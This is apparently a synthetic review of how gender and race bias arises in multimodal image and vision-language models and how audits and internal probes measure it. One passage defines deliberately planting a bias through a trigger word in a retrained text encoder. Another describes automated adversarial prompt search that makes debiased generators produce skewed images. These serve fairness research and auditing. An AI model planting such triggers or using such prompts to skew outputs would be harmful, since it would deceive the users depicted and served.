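# Bias in the Internal Representations of Multimodal AI Models: Detecting and Correcting Biased Outputs

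## How a prompt becomes an image, and where gender and race are encoded

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Developers train both kinds on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, which do not show all people equally often in all roles. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, sorted 1.83 million images by occupation from LAION-5B, the web collection behind the widely used Stable Diffusion models. Women appeared less often in pictures of science and engineering and more often in those of the arts and caregiving.

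Models learn these patterns along with everything else in their training data. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies no gender or race, yet the resulting images may show mostly men or mostly white people. Gender, race and age are protected attributes, which are traits on which people should not face unfair treatment. Generated people have no actual gender or racial identity, so counts of women or Black people in generated images measure perceived traits, which a classifier or human rater infers from each image. Most studies use only two gender categories.

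Most current image generators have the same three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a large network then builds a compressed picture out of random noise, and a decoder expands that picture into pixels. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) treats each part as a place where bias can enter.

### The text encoder

The encoder splits "a photo of a doctor" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. Two common encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and T5, a Google language model trained on text alone. The image generator FLUX.1 uses both. According to *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), T5 supplies the fine linguistic structure,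 while a single summary vector from CLIP carries global traits, including demographic ones. The paper gives this division as its reason for working on CLIP but does not measure it.

Two dimensions are enough to show how an association with gender looks in such a space. Let the horizontal axis stand for medical content and the vertical axis for perceived gender, and give three prompts these invented coordinates:

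- "doctor, man": (0.94, 0.34)
- "doctor, woman": (0.94, −0.34)
- "doctor": (0.99, 0.14)

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. All three vectors here have a length of about 1, so the cosine is approximately the sum of the products of their coordinates. For "doctor" and "doctor, man" it is 0.94 × 0.99 + 0.34 × 0.14, or about 0.98. For "doctor" and "doctor, woman" it is about 0.88, so the prompt without a gender is closer to "doctor, man".

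Subtracting "doctor, woman" from "doctor, man" gives the vector (0, 0.68). Its direction is called an attribute direction because a trait, here perceived gender, changes along it. The neutral prompt is at 0.14 along this direction, but with an unbiased encoder it would be at zero.

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, apply the same arithmetic to CLIP. Their bias index for an occupation is the neutral prompt's similarity to the male version minus its similarity to the female version (about 0.1 in the invented example). They computed a gender lean for 16 occupations, then generated 100 videos from a neutral prompt for each of four occupations. "CEO" and "doctor" gave mostly men, and "nurse" and "teacher" mostly women, in line with the embeddings. They conclude that the text encoder is the primary source of the bias. Four occupations are weak evidence for that, since a video network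 trained on similarly skewed footage could produce the same pattern even if the encoder were unbiased.

The measured gap between the male and female versions of an occupation can be small. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) reports that the CLIP similarity to "firefighter" is 0.971 for the male version and 0.919 for the female version. For "professor", the similarities are 0.968 and 0.950.

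The evidence on race inside CLIP is harder to interpret. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether CLIP places photographs of men nearer to engineering and photographs of women nearer to caregiving. The effect was 0.57 standard deviations for men against women, and 1.57 for white men against Black women. The second comparison varies both gender and race, so it cannot show how much race contributes alone. The test also concerns the half of CLIP that processes images, whereas Stable Diffusion uses only the half that processes text.

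The invented example cheats in one respect: gender has an axis to itself. Suppose the male doctors in the training images were also older than the female ones. Then subtracting one embedding from the other would give a direction that changes age as well as gender. Entanglement is the name for such a link between a protected attribute and another concept, where changing one changes the other. It occurs deeper in the model too. Each layer of a network outputs numbers, its activations, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Editing a whole layer to alter gender can therefore alter other things in the picture. (Their remedy relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many.)

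### Denoising, cross-attention and the decoder

A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, developers mix an image x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. Each round is a denoising step; a typical run has a few dozen. A different random start gives a different doctor, which means that a prompt corresponds to a whole distribution of pictures. One male doctor is no evidence of anything. A skew shows only over many images.

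The network has learned which pictures are common, and a neutral prompt allows it to produce those. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work in which demographic disparities already emerge during denoising. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied when bias arises in a simpler case, a model of handwritten digits whose background colours mostly matched the digit. They injected fresh noise at different moments, which changed how often colour and digit matched in the middle of the process but made almost no difference near the start or end. The experiment tested colour rather than gender, but it makes it plausible that a window of steps in the middle matters most for traits like gender too.

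The prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention. As *MIST* (2024) sets out, the network computes a query Q for each region of the emerging image, and a key K and a value V for each token of the prompt. The weights

A = softmax(QᵀK / √m),

with m the length of the vectors, say how strongly each region draws on each token, and each region then receives the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. The region that will become a face draws heavily on "doctor". If the embedding of "doctor" leans male, the lean arrives there, and at every step anew.

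Stable Diffusion and related models save computation by denoising a compressed version of the image, which the decoder turns into pixels in the final step. Smith and colleagues argue that the compression favours features that dominate the training data and may discard finer ones, such as particular skin tones or non-Western facial structures, which the decoder cannot restore. The worry is reasonable, but they do not test it.

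Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 represented "person" as closer to "man" than to "woman" at every stage of generating an image. They took captions containing the word "person", made copies with "man" and "woman" instead, and generated images from all three versions starting from the same random noise. The neutral text embedding had a similarity of 0.931 with the masculine one and 0.909 with the feminine one. The figures were 0.798 and 0.770 after the last denoising step, and 0.808 and 0.794 for the finished images, as encoded by CLIP.

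Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and persists from there, but their results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 complicate this. That version has a different text encoder, in which the gap shrinks to 0.002, yet the gap after denoising is still 0.023, not far below the 0.028 of version 1.4. The comparison between the text embedding and the denoised result is rough, because similarities from different spaces do not share a scale.

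### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows the prompt only loosely. Nearly all systems strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt p and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program extrapolates from the second prediction through the first:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · (ε(x, p) − ε(x, ∅)).

Users can change the guidance scale w. At w = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and higher values exaggerate what the prompt adds. Some papers write 1 + w in place of w, so 0 on their scale corresponds to 1 here. The default is 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.0 in FLUX.2.

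Guidance that exaggerates "doctor" also exaggerates what the model associates with doctors. In theory, guidance samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ, where x is the picture, y is the prompt and w is the guidance strength. Suppose a model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and for the prompt "doctor", p(y | x) is twice as high for any picture of a man as for any picture of a woman. At w = 1, the odds of drawing a man are 2 to 1, or 67%. At w = 3, they are 2³ to 1, or 89%. Real sampling follows this formula only approximately.

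Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect on 33 occupations. Raising the scale of FLUX.2 from 1 to 5 moved the share of women by 15.9 percentage points for an average occupation, from the lowest value to the highest. For race in Stable Diffusion 3, across four groups, the corresponding range was 20.2 points. They therefore split the total bias of a model in two:

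total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share).

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. Audits differ on what the target should be.

In FLUX.2, guidance increased the real-world majority gender's share of the images in 96.2% of the prompts for male-majority jobs, but in only 39.6% of those for female-majority jobs. Kim and colleagues trace this difference to the empty prompt, whose pictures lean female. The guidance formula subtracts the model's prediction for the empty prompt, which moves the result toward men. When they shifted the empty prompt toward "male", the difference in amplification between male-majority and female-majority jobs fell from 8.2 to 4.7 points in FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3. This is decent evidence for their explanation, because changing the suspected cause reduced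 the effect.

### U-Nets, transformers and images made of tokens

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 is a U-Net, which shrinks its representation of the image layer by layer to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it again, with cross-attention layers along the way. Researchers call the activations at the bottleneck h-space. Shi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kwon and others, note that directions in h-space often carry meaning. Shifting the activations along one of these directions can change a recognisable trait of the picture, which makes h-space a natural place to look for gender.

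Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the compressed image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In the multimodal version, patch tokens and text tokens attend to one another in shared layers. This version has no separate cross-attention and no narrow middle, so methods built around those two parts of a U-Net need to be adapted. Zhong and colleagues say researchers understand these transformers less well than U-Nets.

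Unified models instead generate an image the way a language model writes a sentence, one token at a time. Given the prompt x, the language model predicts image tokens z from a tokenizer's fixed vocabulary, each with probability P(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on 50 occupations in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*. Their gender score, the difference between the shares of men and women, was 0.90 for Janus-Pro (a split of about 95 to 5), compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion.

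To locate the source of the bias, Liu and colleagues examined one of the models, VILA-U. The image tokens it generated for a neutral prompt were most similar to those it generated when the prompt named the group that dominated its images. The bias was therefore present before the decoder ran, which points to the language model. Their evidence that the tokenizer isn't the source is weaker. A simple classifier, or probe, could identify gender accurately from the tokenizer's embeddings, and the decoder produced images of whatever group a prompt named. These results show that the tokenizer preserves gender, but they don't rule out that it also adds bias.

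Vision-language models work in the opposite direction, from image to text. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. An image of 336 × 336 pixels, divided into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. In many designs, a small network converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the patches and words as one sequence and generates its answer token by token. Associations with gender or race can enter through the vision encoder or the language model. For example, patches that show an apron may raise the probability of the word "woman" even if the person's face is out of frame.

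### Kinds of bias

Representation skew means that some groups appear more or less often in a model's outputs than in a stated reference. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US workforce statistics. SDXL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The measured skew depends on the reference, because outputs that match the workforce can still be far from an even split.

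Stereotyping links a group to a role, trait or setting without any such link in the prompt. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bianchi and others, in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced faces with dark skin.

Depiction bias concerns how people appear, not how many appear, so it remains even when the prompt specifies the group, and a set of images with equal numbers of women and men can still have it. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found that objects named in the prompt appeared equally for both genders, while objects the prompt didn't specify did not. In an earlier version of the study, "family" scored 0.11 and "baseball team" 0.91 on a scale from 0 (only with women) to 1 (only with men).

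A model amplifies bias when its outputs are more skewed than its training data. In the standard example, from a study by Seshadri and others that Smith and colleagues cite, women made up about 10% of the engineers in generated images, compared with 25% in the training images. Roos and colleagues warn that many papers use the word "amplification" after comparing outputs with the real workforce, which does not show whether the model exaggerated the bias in its data or copied it. They add that Seshadri and others attributed much of the apparent amplification to a mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts. Friedrich and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplified the gender bias of LAION-5B for 56% of occupations, mirrored it for 22% and reduced it for 22%.

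### A biased representation is not a biased output

A model's internal representations are biased when they place neutral concepts closer to one group than to another, and its outputs are biased when the images or text it produces are skewed. The evidence does not support inferring one kind of bias from the other.

The best evidence that biased embeddings lead to biased images is an experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues, who trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 images with equal numbers of men and women in each category. Only the word embeddings were biased. "Nurse" had a similarity of 0.441 with "woman" and 0.255 with "man", while "philosopher" was closer to "man". Women appeared in 59.6% of the model's pictures of nurses, 44.6% of those of philosophers and 50.4% of those of a "person". These differences are in the predicted directions, but only 109 nurses and 130 philosophers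 were left after unusable images were removed. With so few images, the figure for nurses is at the edge of what chance would produce from an even split, and the figure for philosophers is well within it. Biased embeddings can therefore probably skew outputs on their own, though the effect here was mild.

In a full-size model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Kuchlous and colleagues found only a mild correlation across 146 professions between the gender lean of the embedding and the share of men in the images. They also proved that a neutral prompt whose embedding is close enough to that of "female nurse" must produce almost the same images, but conceded that it would have to be extremely close. A lean can also have no visible effect. When Zhong and colleagues added "male" or "female" to the prompt, the people in the videos matched the word in every occupation tested.

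Changing the guidance scale or the number of denoising steps can also shift outputs, even though the prompt's embedding stays the same. When Roos and colleagues varied only the number of steps for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. A model's text may also look neutral when its images do not. Liu and colleagues report that the unified model Janus often did not name a gender when asked for the gender of an occupation, but its pictures of the same occupations were heavily skewed.

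Two further terms describe how a bias arose. A planted bias is one someone deliberately adds to a model or its pipeline, for instance by retraining the text encoder so that a harmless-looking word in the prompt makes the model depict every doctor as a man. Bias drift is an unintended change in a model's demographic outputs or associations caused by a later step, such as tuning it on new images, distilling it into a smaller and faster model, or training it on its own outputs. Showing drift requires measuring the same model before and after the step. The gap between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is not evidence of drift, because developers trained the two models separately.

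## Audits that count who appears in generated images

An output audit does not require access to a model's internals. The auditor writes prompts that leave gender or race unspecified, generates many images for each prompt, labels the people in them and compares each group's share with a reference. The choices made at each step can change the result.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran a typical audit on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They combined 62 occupations with four prompt templates and generated 500 images for each combination. They used a face detector to discard images that did not show exactly one face, then used CLIP to label each person male or female, keeping only labels with a probability of at least 0.9. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced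 mostly images of women. The direction of the skew therefore depended on the prompt's wording, which an audit using only one of these templates would have missed.

### Equal shares, real-world shares and equal quality

Smith and colleagues found three reference standards in the research. Demographic parity means equal shares for all groups, regardless of their real-world shares. Proportional representation means shares that match outside statistics, usually those of the US workforce. Performance parity means equal image quality, so a request for a female doctor should produce as sharp and accurate a picture as a request for a male one, regardless of how often each appears when the prompt names no gender.

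A common measure of the distance from a reference is the fairness discrepancy, the Euclidean distance between the observed shares and the reference shares. For 80% men and 20% women against an even split, it is

√((0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.5)²) = √0.18 ≈ 0.42.

The same images would score 0 when compared with the workforce if men also held 80% of the real jobs. When images are compared with equal shares for each group, the highest possible score is 0.71 for two groups and 0.87 for four, so a gender score with two groups is not directly comparable to a race score with four.

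Smith and colleagues object that researchers rarely defend their choice of reference. Choosing an even split as the target is a value judgement, and so is choosing to match today's workforce. A model can also produce an even split but serve one group badly, for instance by drawing its members less accurately.

They also separate target fairness from threshold fairness. Target fairness means measuring how far a model's outputs are from a stated ideal. Threshold fairness also requires stating in advance how large a distance is acceptable, ideally with an allowance for sampling error, so that a model can pass or fail. Most of the studies they reviewed use only a target, which they consider adequate for exploration but not for claiming that a model is fair. The two are not always easy to distinguish. Naik and Nushi reported in 2023 that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points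 of US workforce figures, and the survey lists their study under targets in one place and thresholds in another.

### How many images are enough

An observed share p from n images has a 95% interval of approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 58 of 100 images show men, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. This includes 50%, so the count is compatible with a balanced model. For 580 men in 1,000 images, the interval is 55% to 61%, which excludes 50%. Roos and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, a more conservative version that also works for small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%.

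An audit may need a large sample to show that a model meets a threshold. Suppose men must make up between 45% and 55% of the images. If 52 of 100 images show men, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 62%, which extends beyond both limits, so the result is inconclusive. If 1,040 of 2,000 do, the interval is 50% to 54%, which is within the limits, so the model passes. An audit that finds no skew may therefore have used too few images to detect one.

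The fairness discrepancy also overstates imbalance in small samples, because it can't be negative and so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly balanced model would score 0.17 on average with 10 images per prompt and 0.06 with 100. Auditors who test many occupations will also get some false alarms. Among 62 perfectly balanced occupations, about three would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance.

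### Searching for prompts that skew a model

A fixed list of prompts tests only what its writer thought of. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a language model write the prompts instead. It builds each prompt token by token, under instructions not to mention gender, and a search program scores the possible continuations by

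log P(s) + λ · log P(a | s).

P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt s, and including it keeps the prompt readable. P(a | s) is the probability that the image will show the target group a, such as men. A probe estimates this probability from the image generator's internal activations during denoising, averaged over ten random starts. Raising λ gives more weight to the skew and less to natural wording. The program keeps the ten best candidates after each token, and producing a finished prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on an H100 chip.

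Plitsis and colleagues produced 100 prompts with each method, removed those that revealed the gender, and generated ten images from each remaining prompt. They tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version whose text encoder Shen and others had tuned to reduce bias. The table shows the target group's share of the images, with the search run at λ = 100.

| Source of the prompts | Men, original | Men, debiased | Women, original | Women, debiased |
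|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation list written by people | 53% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 27% | 36% |
| Language model told to skew subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| Automated search | 91% | 76% | 66% | 42% |

The 53% in the top row averages occupations that skew male with occupations that skew female, so it does not show balance within each occupation. An auditor has to measure each prompt's distance from the reference before averaging, or opposite skews cancel out. Plitsis and colleagues attribute the debiased model's 49% to real balance on prompts like those on the list.

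That balance did not hold for other prompts. The share of men rose from 49% to 76% under the search, but 10 of those 27 points appeared as soon as a language model wrote ordinary prompts. Telling the language model to skew the images subtly produced 73% men, which is within the margin of error of the search result. For women, the search did no better than that instruction and worse than the plain occupation list.

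The search worked better against the correction method of Shi and colleagues, which acts during generation. It raised the share of men to 67%, compared with 46% for the instructed language model. On FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the instructed language model did better, reaching 81% and 79% men, compared with at most 68% and 71% for the search. Plitsis and colleagues ran the search on those models with one random start instead of ten to save computation, which may have weakened it. The results are good evidence that a debiased model can still produce skewed images from readable prompts, but much weaker evidence that finding such prompts takes an elaborate search.

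In some of the prompts, small details were enough to skew the gender of the person shown. An engineer "mentally focusing on a complex design problem" was always a man in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a "warm smile" was a woman 85% of the time. Other prompts are hard to call gender-neutral. One describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, and one of the illustrated examples contains the word "her". A model that draws a woman when the prompt mentions a red dress is arguably following the prompt rather than showing bias.

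### An audit of 103 models

Results from one generator may not hold for another. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), three generators drew between 82% and 100% of surgeons as men, while OpenAI's drew 82% as women.

The audit by Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, covered 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. It did not count men and women, however. Vice and colleagues prompted each model for 100 random objects, generated three images of each, and had a captioning model list what the images contained. They then computed three quantities:

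- Distribution bias, B, shows whether a few unrequested objects keep recurring. They sort these objects by frequency, scale the frequencies from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve. A small area means that a few objects dominate.
- Hallucination, H, is 1 minus the overlap between the requested and the depicted objects, divided by all objects in either group. If the prompt asks for an apple and the picture shows an apple and a tree, H is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.
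- The miss rate, M, is the share of images in which a separate classifier does not recognise the requested object.

The combined score is −(ln B + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)), and lower values mean less bias. General-purpose models averaged −1.60 and photorealistic ones −1.59, compared with −1.16 for art models and −1.15 for anime models. Over the 28 months, the general-purpose models improved, while the art and anime models got worse.

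The score defines bias very broadly. It penalises a model tuned to draw anime characters for producing them, even though that is the purpose of the tuning. The improvement among general-purpose models is also uneven. Lower scores indicate less bias, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored −1.64, version 2.1 −1.69 and version 3.5 Large −1.77, but SDXL, released between the last two, scored −1.45. Vice and colleagues class SDXL as photorealistic, which excludes it from the general-purpose trend.

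The evidence is mixed on whether newer models depict women or Black people more fairly, and the question can't be answered from these figures. *BiasIG* (2026) reports better fairness baselines in recent general-purpose models, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* found no steady improvement from one Stable Diffusion generation to the next.

### Do models exaggerate their training data?

An audit can also use the training data as its reference, to test for amplification. Seshadri and colleagues define the amplification for an occupation as

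|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation. For engineers, with G at 10% and T at 25%, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average was 12.57 points, leaving out occupations whose skew changed direction.

This is puzzling, because training rewards a model for reproducing its data. Seshadri and colleagues traced much of the effect to the training captions, since people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics. Audit prompts never state gender, so the closer comparison is with training images whose captions also omit it. Among such images of engineers, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

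They then made the comparison fairer in steps. Dropping captions that mention gender cut the average amplification to 8.66 points. Choosing captions worded like the prompts cut it to 6.76, and doing both cut it to 4.35. Using the training captions themselves as prompts cut it to 0.68, but that figure had to be small because more than half of the captions state a gender, and the model generated that gender 98% of the time. The result for captions without gender words, 2.05 points, is more informative.

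So the mismatch accounts for most of the apparent amplification, but not all of it. With the template "A portrait photo of", 8.72 points remained after both adjustments to the captions. The explanation doesn't change the results for a user who types "engineer" and gets 10% women, but it does affect the likely remedy, which Seshadri and colleagues suggest could include rewriting training captions to resemble users' prompts.

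Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested the link to the training data on a much larger scale. They labelled the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M and generated images for 3,710 social categories with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a straight-line fit across categories, the share of women in the data explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated images. This shows a strong link to the training data but does not settle the dispute about amplification, because if a model doubled every skew in its data, a straight line would still fit perfectly, with a steeper slope. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not white.

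In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) give evidence that models can amplify bias without any mismatch in wording. They trained diffusion models without prompts on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the people are women. A model with two encoding blocks, the stages that compress the image, generated 59.7% women. The share rose with every added block and reached 71.2% with six. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one generated 59.2%, so the increase here came from depth rather than size.

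Captions can't have caused this result, because there were none. Hakemi and colleagues propose that deeper networks merge neighbouring memories of training images, and that each merged memory reflects the majority. Their experiments support the effect better than they support this explanation, which rests largely on an analogy with a simpler algorithm. Small models of faces also don't show how much of the gap in Stable Diffusion has the same cause.

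The same trained model can also produce images that are more or less skewed than its training data, depending on the sampling settings. Roos and colleagues trained models on coloured digits and on faces whose age labels each appeared mostly with one gender, so they knew the exact skew in the data. The outputs were less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few sampling steps, and more skewed with strong guidance. A claim that a model amplifies bias is therefore incomplete unless it includes the sampling settings.

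### Errors in the labels

Larger samples do not correct labeling errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of women as men and 2% of men as women. In a set of 1,000 images split evenly between women and men, it would label 540 as men. The 95% confidence interval would be 51% to 57%, so the auditor would report a skew toward men that does not exist. Adding more images would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

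Buolamwini and Gebru found uneven mistakes of this kind in an early audit of commercial face-analysis software, which erred most often on darker-skinned women (cited in Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026, *Colorism in Multimodal AI*). Classifiers can also rely on stereotypes. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that theirs sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

Even people disagree about which race label fits an image. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between each person and the classifier. The classifier agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did, but neither human labels nor the classifier's labels are a firm standard of truth.

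Finer scales avoid some of the crude categories. Maurya and colleagues labelled portraits on the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale, after testing three labelling models and 60 people on photographs with reference labels. Skin tone is not the same as race, though. In gender audits, the usual confidence filters make the two-category labels even cruder, because they discard people whom the classifier can't confidently label male or female.

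Even with perfect labels, a balanced count does not show what produced the balance. One developer might remove the male lean from the embedding of "doctor", while another adds "female" to half of all prompts and leaves the model unchanged. Both methods would produce 50% women, but Smith and colleagues warn that the bias may return when someone runs the second developer's model without the added words. The count would also miss depiction bias, such as different poses for women and men.

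## Measurements of gender and race inside a model

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out why a count is balanced or skewed. The three main ways to detect gender or race there are to train a classifier on the activations, to compare the activations with the embeddings of words such as "woman" and "man", and to map the image regions that respond to such words. All three methods find signs of gender in current models. Showing that a model uses this information is harder and generally requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

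### Trained probes

A linear probe computes w · h + b from an activation vector h and predicts, for example, "woman" if the result is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Accuracy on new examples measures how well a flat boundary separates the two groups. The weights also give an attribute direction, since moving h along w raises the score for "woman".

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, used probes to find where Stable Diffusion 1.5 sets a person's gender when the prompt does not specify it. They generated images from "a photo of a person", saved the activations of each layer at each denoising step, and labelled the finished images with a CLIP-based classifier. They trained a separate probe for every layer and step. Because the prompt never named a gender, the probes could not rely on a gender word. Accuracy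 was highest around the middle of the U-Net. It was also higher after the self-attention layers, where regions of the image exchange information, than after the cross-attention layers, where they draw on the prompt.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but activations can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish whether a model that encodes traits such as race uses them. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports that three breast-density models fine-tuned to predict race were 73% to 76% accurate, whether or not race had varied in the original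 training data. The fine-tuning may have supplied some of the information, which is a risk with any probe powerful enough to learn the task from scratch.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that a probe can find information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does use. They studied a vision model trained to count shapes, copying the activations of single patches from one image into another and checking whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations of those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same kind of patch, but swapping its activations changed the predicted count.

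Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a language model that judged statements true or false. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they removed internal features that a truth probe relied on but that had little influence on the model's answers, and 6% of the answers flipped. Removing random features flipped 1%, while removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answers flipped between 13% and 27%. The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements they had not used to select the features.

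Zaleska and colleagues tested their probes by pushing the activations along the probes' directions, toward "man" for some batches of images and toward "woman" for others. Without the push, the fairness discrepancy for gender was 0.564, or a split of about 90 to 10. Pushing after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365 (76 to 24), and pushing after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085 (56 to 44). These results show that the directions affect the output, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that gender is normally determined in self-attention, because an artificial push may work at a point that matters little in ordinary generation.

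### Comparison with reference words

A probe must be trained on labelled examples, and what it learns depends on them. Comparing activations with a fixed reference requires no such training. The bias index of Zhong and colleagues did this for CLIP's text embeddings, and *LightFair* (2025) made a similar comparison using images as the reference. It found that the embedding of "CEO" was closer to the average embedding of male images than to that of female images, while the reverse was true for "nurse". Occupations with a larger gap between the two also produced more skewed images.

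Inside a vision-language model, the activation of an image patch and the embedding of a word may have the same length but lie in different parts of the space, so their similarity may mean little. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) therefore compares patches with words in context. It runs almost 3 million captions through the language model, saves the word vectors at eight layers, and finds the nearest ones to each patch. GPT-5 judged the resulting descriptions meaningful for an average of 68% of patches across 15 models. Two older methods, which compare patches with the model's input or output vocabulary, reached 32% and 24%. How much a patch appears to encode therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with.

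Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, built a gender score on this method, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). For a patch t in layer ℓ, they find the k nearest entries in a balanced list of male and female words and compute

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) · Σ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is +1 for a female word such as "mother" and −1 for a male word such as "father". They use k = 20, so a patch with 14 female and 6 male words nearest to it scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole image is the average over the 5% of patches with the most extreme scores, which would be about 29 patches out of 576. Setting k to 10 or 50 changed the measured gender difference by less than 15%. (The printed list has only 42 words, so the full reference set must contain more entries.)

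Several controls support the score. It was near zero for ten scenes without people, and adding a man or a woman to a scene shifted the patches showing that person in the expected direction. Shuffling the labels, so that "mother" might count as male and "father" as female, reduced the signal by 98%. This rules out the possibility that any arbitrary division of the words would produce the score, which was a risk because averaging only the most extreme patches can turn noise into large values. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses a similar control for a CLIP-style encoder to estimate how large the measured bias would be without any gender structure.

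The score could pass the shuffled-label test without detecting a person's gender, because anything else that the model associates more with the female words than with the male ones, such as a colour, would also pass. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of a piece of clothing, a pink hat roughly halved the male signal from construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal from nurses compared with blue scrubs.

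They also trained a probe on 200 images in which gender was visible. It reached 97% accuracy at layer 4, but on ambiguous images its predictions correlated at only 0.52 with the association score. The two measures therefore share about a quarter of their variation and are far from interchangeable.

### Female associations and male answers

The main experiment used images in which nobody's gender was visible. Marin-Llobet and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate faceless or covered figures in 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. They gave the remaining images, more than 800, to four open-weight models. When the prompt asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually said the person was male. A second prompt required the models to guess male or female.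 The table shows the percentage of male guesses for nine of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
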